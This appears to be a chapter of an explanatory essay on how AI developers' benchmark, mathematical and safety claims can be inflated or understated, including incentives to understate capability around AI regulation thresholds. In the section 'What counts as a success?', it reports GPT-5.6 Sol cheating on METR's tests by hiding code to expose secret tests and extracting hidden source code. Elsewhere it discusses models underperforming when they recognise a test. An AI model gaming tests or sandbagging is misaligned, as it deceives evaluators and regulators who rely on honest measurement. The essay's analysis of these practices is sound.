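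The preview had also trained on 75% of the public training puzzles, while the released model hadn't. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, so OpenAI broke no rule by using them. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus accepted that such training is not uncommon in the field, but complained that OpenAI's launch video hadn't made it clear and that Altman had added to the confusion by saying OpenAI hadn't "targeted" the test.

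The December result did indicate how well a later product would perform. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Astra, a model it sold to ordinary subscribers. An expensive preview can be a useful forecast as long as the developer doesn't present it as a product's performance.

Spending limits would make scores easier to compare, but they are hard to maintain as tests get longer. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, and all eight Astra runs in the table above cost more than that.

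The version of the model matters in safety tests too. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the version tested lacked Astra's production safeguards. The version on general sale refuses to write such attacks. A government assessing the danger needs the score without safeguards, because someone might steal the model or get around its refusals, while a security firm choosing a product needs to know what the safeguarded version will do.

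### The best of 27 models

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with an LMArena score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. The launch material attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

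*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million votes from the LMArena leaderboard and found that LMArena let a few favoured developers test many model variants privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it launched Llama 4.

Choosing the best score raises it even if every variant is equally good. Suppose all 27 have a true rating of 1,400, and the limited number of votes adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean:

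expected best score ≈ 1,400 + 2.0 × 10 = 1,420

The developer gains 20 points without improving the model. Each of the first few variants adds more than later ones, since the best of three would gain about 8 points on average and the best of 100 about 25. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit, such as three private variants at a time, but that would still leave a noticeable bias. Their other main proposal, to publish every variant's score permanently, is better because readers could see how many variants the developer tried.

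A 20-point lead makes little difference to a user. Under the usual chess rating formula, the higher-rated model would win about 53% of votes against the other. But leading models are often so close that 20 points would move one up several places, giving its developer a higher rank to advertise.

More votes reduce the problem. Against evenly matched opponents, about 1,200 votes give an error of 10 points, and 4,800 votes would halve both the error and the expected gain. LMArena could also discard the private votes and rate the chosen variant using only new ones, which would remove the luck from its expected score. Testing several versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and part of the winner's lead is usually genuine because real variants differ in quality.

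LMArena replied that it invites every developer to submit more models, and that one developer's decision to run more tests doesn't make the system unfair to the others. This is a reasonable point about access, provided smaller developers know they can do the same, but equal access doesn't correct the upward bias in the published score.

Private testing can also supply useful training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all LMArena's data. In their experiment, raising the share of LMArena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. The model really did improve at pleasing LMArena's voters, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had noticed that one of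 them appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. They disclosed this interest, and others can check much of their data.

### Astra's changing numbers

Developers can also choose between repeated runs of one model. OpenAI's launch page says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". An embargoed draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published score is 99.9%, which matches the result at high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced the lower score with the higher one. The difference is trivial here, but on a noisier test the best score from six effort levels could be several points too high.

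Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that other numbers had changed within hours. Astra's rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. These percentages fit a test with 41 scored problems, so the drop of almost ten points came from only four problems.

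Sol's reported score on a newer version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Fortune that the higher figure reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it might change the number back. The launch page later showed 5.5% again, with a footnote attributing that score to a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face. Astra's score of 39% is either about seven times Sol's or a little over three times, depending on which Sol figure is used.

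OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Some changes favoured Anthropic, including higher scores for two Claude models on a health test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, wondered whether OpenAI was "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They also pointed out that its technical report omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. It is unclear from the edits whether OpenAI was correcting mistakes or looking for better scores, because it didn't publish a reason for each one. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, who wasn't surprised by the late changes, wants developers to explain what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

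### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems?

In its December 2024 preview of o3, OpenAI also reported that the model had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, a research institute, had built the benchmark and kept most of the problems secret from the public.

When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November, it didn't tell readers that OpenAI had paid for it. It added an acknowledgement to its paper on the day OpenAI announced o3. In January 2025, after it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either, Epoch said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated for more openness. It was also preparing a set of about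 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

A developer can benefit from seeing a test's problems even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. For example, it could notice that many involve number theory and collect more training material in that field. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but the early secrecy left readers thinking that o3 had been tested on problems OpenAI had never seen.

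When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier score depended on leaked answers, because the two tests differed. OpenAI had used more computing power, possibly a better harness, and a different number of problems. o3 solved about 45 of 180 problems in OpenAI's test and about 29 of 290 in Epoch's. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score for o3 with less computing power, close to Epoch's result.

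Testing a model on problems withheld from OpenAI allows a better check. If the model solved 40% of the problems OpenAI had seen but only 10% of equally hard ones it hadn't, prior access would be a likely explanation for the gap. Similar results on both sets would make it much less likely that prior access had raised the score.

### What counts as a success?

Testers also have to decide which answers to accept. In some coding benchmarks, faulty checks have rejected correct programs. In June 2026, METR (2026) faced the opposite problem when GPT-5.6 Sol passed tests by cheating.

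METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using a method not allowed in the task as cheating. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

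| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may understate Sol's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

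METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement, whereas a developer looking for a headline could have announced that its model does nearly seven weeks of work at a time. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the figures to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

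METR had no product to sell, but it wasn't fully independent. OpenAI supplied the access and some of the benchmark results, and had the right to review and approve the report. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a score report should state

A developer announcing a score should state which version of the model was tested and whether customers can use that version. It should also give the harness, the reasoning effort, the cost, and the number of variants and runs behind the chosen score. It should disclose who had seen the questions or answers beforehand and how the testers handled cheating and faulty questions. Any rival's score shown for comparison should come from the same conditions or be labeled as coming from different ones. If the developer later changes a number, it should leave the old one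 visible and explain the change.

For Astra, the main points would fit in a short paragraph:

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves. That score came from a single run at high reasoning effort, which cost $18,817. Scores at other effort levels ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

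All of this information was public within days of the launch, but OpenAI's own page gave readers only the 99.9% and the 7.8%.

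## Are mathematical results harder to exaggerate than test scores?

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

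The exaggeration came from changing a few words. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier described the ten problems as "listed as open", which was true. Weil called them "previously unsolved", which was false, and checking the logic of the solutions wouldn't have exposed his mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That understates what the model did, because finding a paper that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work, though it is a different ability from solving the problem.

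### How a computer checks a proof

Many results that AI companies announced in 2026 came with a formal proof, which is written so that a computer program can check every step. The companies mostly used Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013 to check that code was correct.

Someone first writes the statement in Lean. "There are infinitely many primes" might become "for every whole number n, there is a prime p larger than n", where "prime" is defined elsewhere in the code.

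A person or an AI system then writes the proof. A textbook proof might multiply all the numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and take any prime factor of the result. A Lean proof must also show that this prime factor is larger than n, because dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Many readers would fill in that step for themselves. Helper programs can fill in routine steps.

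Finally, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already verified. This check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so if the AI system or a helper program makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof instead of accepting a false theorem.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends extra precautions for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, putting such proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to cheat. A trusted person should write the theorem statement separately. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, and can also run the proof through a second, independently written checker. These precautions are sensible, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*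 (2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel, now fixed, that let a nonsensical proof receive Lean's ordinary check marks.

Formal proof checking removes the luck that can inflate the best of 27 leaderboard scores. If a developer makes 10,000 attempts at a proof and publishes the only one that passes the kernel, the 9,999 failures don't make that proof any less correct.

### What the check leaves open

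Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem people care about. If somebody defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof that there are infinitely many "primes". The risk of a mismatch is small when the statement is short. Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, and Anthropic reported that humans wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Many mathematicians could check that line. A statement about fluids or quantum fields depends on many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

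Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic didn't claim otherwise. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

The kernel's check doesn't show how many of a proof's ideas came from a human. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, wrote that he had guided Claude to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces his account. Anthropic benefits when Alpöge credits Claude, but he also gave up some personal glory, which makes his account more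 believable. It still doesn't show whether Claude would have found the proof with a less expert partner.

Announcements also tend to leave out the failures. In summer 2026, OpenAI published ten proofs and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set avoids this gap by fixing the list of problems and the budget in advance. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of its 68 problems. At the same success rate, OpenAI would have needed to try 340 problems to get ten proofs, and at $2,000 per attempt, each proof would have cost $68,000. OpenAI's problems and budget were different, so this calculation only illustrates how much leaving out failed attempts can understate the cost of a proof.

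### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. In its proof, OpenAI concludes that it can. TechSpot reported that the work took 88 hours and up to 10,000 AI agents.

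Mathematicians mostly accept the result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's argument.

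There is also a dispute about who deserves credit, which a formal proof cannot settle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems with Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. By OpenAI's own account, then, a rumour about its main competitor influenced its choice of problem.

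### The results of October and November

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. The total made headlines but is a poor measure of ability, because a major theorem and a minor lemma each count as one manuscript.

Later that month, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in a small space, in every dimension. It also said the model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The company released the model's output for both, so experts could start work on them. It withheld a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct"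 before releasing it. Until it is released, outsiders have little evidence for the result beyond OpenAI's claim.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The hypothesis is fairly short to state, and Lean's main library had contained a formal version for years, so reviewers could compare Anthropic's statement of the hypothesis with one Anthropic hadn't written.

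On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, mathematicians know fast ways to calculate the determinant but not the permanent. Both companies claim to have proved that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent, where "fast" means the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the table's size.

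Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz (2026), but its documentation states that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, but RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* said both proofs still needed expert analysis. The two proofs came out about six hours apart and take partly different approaches. If the companies wrote their formal statements independently, the result would be wrong only if both had misstated the problem, which is much less likely than one of them doing so.

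In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have explained it properly. The short gap also fits this change. A company racing a rival has reason to publish as soon as Lean's kernel accepts the proof and explain it later.

The practical value of a theorem is easy to exaggerate even when the theorem is true. On 24 November, OpenAI announced a faster version of the Fourier transform, a calculation used in mobile phones and medical scanners. According to Root.cz, the number of steps is proportional to n × log n in the old method and about n × √(log n) in the new one, where n is the number of data points. For a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would be roughly 4.5 times as fast if each step took the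 same time as before. But the proof doesn't establish how long the steps take on a real chip, and if each took five times as long, the new method would be slower than the old one.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some results can be checked without Lean. It is easy to multiply 7 by 11 and get 77, and fairly easy to start with 77 and find 7 and 11. With numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplication is still easy, but finding the factors can take years of computing. RSA encryption relies on this difference, and in 1991 the company RSA published a list of large numbers and challenged anyone to factor them.

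When researchers factored RSA-240, a number with 240 digits, they published it with both its factors, which SoylentNews reprinted. The factors end in 517 and 447. Since 517 × 447 = 231,099, their product must end in 099, and RSA-240 does. A computer can check all 240 digits in less than a second. Such a result is very strong evidence, no matter who published it or how much money they stood to make, because hardly anyone could publish the right factors without having found them.

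On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent called Devin, published a factor of the 260-digit number RSA-260. Anyone can check the result by dividing RSA-260 by this factor to get the other one. But the factors can't be used to tell how much the AI contributed. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Devin helped to write and tune the software, that the method was already known, and that the computing was worth about $414,000. Lu stressed that he had not found a new mathematical attack on RSA, although his employer would have gained from a bolder claim.

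That November, a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048, which uses 617-digit numbers and protects much of online banking. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard it from a few people. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that no laboratory had publicly claimed to have done it and that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the matter. A laboratory could settle the question by publishing the factors of one such number. Without them, outsiders can't check the rumour, but their absence doesn't disprove it, because a laboratory might have good reasons not to publish.

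### The statements on cryptography

On 2 December, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), confirmed that AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They didn't name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes them as saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That statement doesn't rule out a narrow threat now or a wider one later, but it doesn't support a headline that AI has broken internet encryption.

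Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the government's call to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. In their joint statement, they made no claim about what any model had discovered. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, went further and called what he had heard in a briefing "a big deal", but said he couldn't give all the details yet. Cloudflare sells security services, and nobody outside the briefing could test his description.

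Anthropic was more specific about papers it published that week. The main result concerns the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, but ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems. Anthropic said it had tested whether the method could threaten widely used systems and found that it couldn't, but it also said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics the two standards use. Other researchers can check the theorems in the papers, whereas readers of the agencies' statement have to trust an assessment they can't see.

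### Olympiad medals

Companies can inflate contest scores more easily than mathematical results because much of the claim depends on how the model took the test. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after their models solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 points. Olympiad coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own.

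The written solutions were public, so mathematicians could check them. But the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation couldn't validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies used or whether humans had helped. Today Headline's essay *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* points out that models often write many solutions and submit the best. A team of students who did the same would probably score higher too. Any self-reported company score from the 2026 olympiad raises the same questions.

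In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. They found that leading AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then tried the problems with an unreleased model and estimated that at least six of its solutions were probably correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. The rules barred humans from contributing mathematical ideas, yet OpenAI's model had worked with human experts, and the company's chief scientist admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". A Lean proof would have settled whether each solution was correct, but not whether the experts had helped too much.

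### Which part of the claim is protected

When a company publishes a Lean proof or the factors of a large number, others can check the result regardless of the company's commercial motives. Those motives can still distort the claims it adds, such as "previously unsolved", "autonomous" or "for less than $2,000". The boldest claim added to Alpöge's result was Musk's "superintelligence". Mathematics is unusual because a program can check every attempt, so a developer can run thousands of agents and keep only the work that passes. No such program exists for legal advice or cancer treatment, so a system that depends on one to catch its mistakes could be much less reliable in those fields than its theorems suggest.

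## When does a company gain by understating what its AI can do?

A company has reason to understate what its AI can do when a contract or law makes greater capability expensive, as the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once did for Microsoft. Suppose a law requires audits costing $20 million a year for any model that scores above 80% on some test. A model that scores 81% would then cost its developer $20 million a year more than one that scores 79%, although customers could hardly tell them apart.

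Suppose a rule requires expensive audits for any model that scores 80% or more on a capability test. A developer whose model scores just above 80% can avoid the expense by selling a slightly weaker model, or by selling the stronger one and reporting 79%. Misreporting is worse for the public because the more dangerous model is then in use without the audits. The temptation is greatest just above the threshold, since a developer whose model scores 95% has much less to gain from a small adjustment.

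### Forty-nine employees

Economists have measured this effect in France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. At that size, a firm has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees in the tax records and a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

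In the model, some firms stay small to avoid the duties. If the duties cost €60,000 a year, a firm that would earn only €40,000 more by growing from 49 to 55 employees is better off staying at 49. A firm that would earn €500,000 more by growing to 120 employees accepts the duties.

But much of the bulge may come from under-reporting, since employers supply the headcounts in the tax records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted each firm's workforce from payroll records, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 real employees were much more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that careless bookkeeping wouldn't produce.

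Firms could understate their headcount because a wrong number on the tax form carried no tax penalty, and a union looking for firms without a works council usually had only the declared number to go on. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49 employees, so in practice the duty to have one depended on the number the employer reported.

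Garicano and colleagues also report a jump at 50 employees in payroll data, though it is less clear, so some firms may really have stopped hiring. The recount by Askenazy and colleagues is the better test of misreporting because it uses the same definition of workforce as the tax form. The recount also casts doubt on the estimated cost of the rules, since a firm that hides two employees avoids much of the expense.

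### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently when they were being tested. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 and realised they couldn't meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. So they wrote software that recognised the published driving pattern used in laboratory tests. The car ran its full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Engineers later made the software check the steering wheel's angle as well, presumably because a car tested on laboratory rollers doesn't need to be steered.

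Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and regulators' routine checks didn't catch the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The researchers received about $69,000 for the project, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

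Volkswagen spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent-sounding explanations. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, announced new screening for software that cheats emissions tests one week after it formally accused the company, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

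In both cases, somebody found the truth using a second measurement that the company couldn't easily manipulate. A developer could in principle train an AI model to underperform when it recognises a test, but the developer has simpler ways to get a low score.

### What the AI thresholds measure

The main laws set thresholds based on training compute, the developer's revenue, and what the model can do. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, or basic calculations, used to train the model, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations.

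| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | A way to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Leave some computing out of the count, or argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for most duties | A published safety framework that the developer must follow, incident reports | Have little revenue, or write a framework with high capability levels |
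| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two figures, after amendments | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | As in California |

Illinois has added its own law, SB 315, to this group.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect public health, safety or society as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the duties that follow. The provider must report itself within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*.

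A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

which is just under the line. If the developer spends another 2 × 10^24 operations on generating artificial training data and on fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that both activities count. A developer that left them out would be in the same position as a French firm that forgot two employees.

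Compute is fairly hard to hide from an inspector because it leaves invoices and electricity bills. Its greater weakness as a measure is that it's only a rough guide to ability. A developer could stay below the compute threshold by using a more efficient training method, or by having a small model do more computation when customers use it. The Commission can respond by designating a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

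The EU's line is also low by current standards. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to raising it. The leading developers can't realistically stay below 10^25. But they can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from a model's capabilities that it doesn't pose one, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. Poor test results help a provider make that case.

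Revenue is harder to misstate because accountants check it, but it doesn't measure danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and a frontier model but no customers would be exempt from most of California's SB 53. A large company would find it harder to avoid the law by moving its model into a small subsidiary, because the law also counts affiliates' revenue.

Neither California nor New York sets a level of AI capability in its law. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. A level such as "critical" for cybersecurity therefore has legal consequences, but the developer defines the level, runs the tests and interprets the results.

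The penalties differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% is €1.2 billion. If an honest report would delay a launch and cost that company €300 million, hiding the result pays if the chance of receiving the full fine is below 25%. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the same company even if it were certain to be caught, though the damage to its reputation might.

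### Ways to get a low result

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. Developers have less reason to make that effort when a high score would bring extra duties than when they want a record. If a law had set a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could have reported Astra's 62.7% instead of its 99.9% and truthfully said that the score came from the benchmark's standard harness.

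The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model breaks into a test network on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A safety report that gives only the 10% figure is accurate, but it understates the risk from a criminal who can try repeatedly.

A developer can also run its safety tests on an early version of the model. The reason is often innocent, since the tests take weeks and companies want to launch soon after training ends. But if the last weeks of training improve the model's hacking skills, the report will describe a weaker model than the one on sale.

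The simplest way to understate what an AI can do is not to test it. Unravelling, in which outsiders infer a bad result from a company's silence, depends on the company having a result to hide. A company that never ran the test can honestly say it has no evidence of a dangerous ability.

A developer can also understate what a model can do by interpreting a capability level's definition narrowly. OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity involves attacks on well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If a model needed one hint from an expert per attack, its developer could argue that it falls short of the level, even though a criminal group with a single expert could use it to attack a hundred companies.

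Developers say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a given capability level when they apply safeguards without being sure the model needs them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it two months later with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. The practice is sensible because an accident could happen before there is proof. But a company can use the phrase whether it is 2% or 95% sure that the model has reached the level, so a ministry that has planned to act at that point won't know whether to start.

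Finally, a developer can change the threshold, or what happens when a model reaches it, as its models get close.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, which had taken effect in January. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

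OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, in case a model deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

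OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

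The case is poor evidence of deliberate understatement, because a company that wanted to hide its model's abilities would be unlikely to announce the high cyber rating. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it after building the model, and chose the tests, and each time it reached the answer that let it launch. An honest company with a badly drafted policy might have done the same, so such a policy is a weak safeguard.

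OpenAI promoted GPT-5.3-Codex to customers as able to take on long-running tasks. That doesn't contradict the safety report, since a model can work for hours under supervision without having the autonomy the framework describes. Still, comparing a company's sales page with its safety report can sometimes reveal that it is presenting the same model as strong to buyers and weak to regulators.

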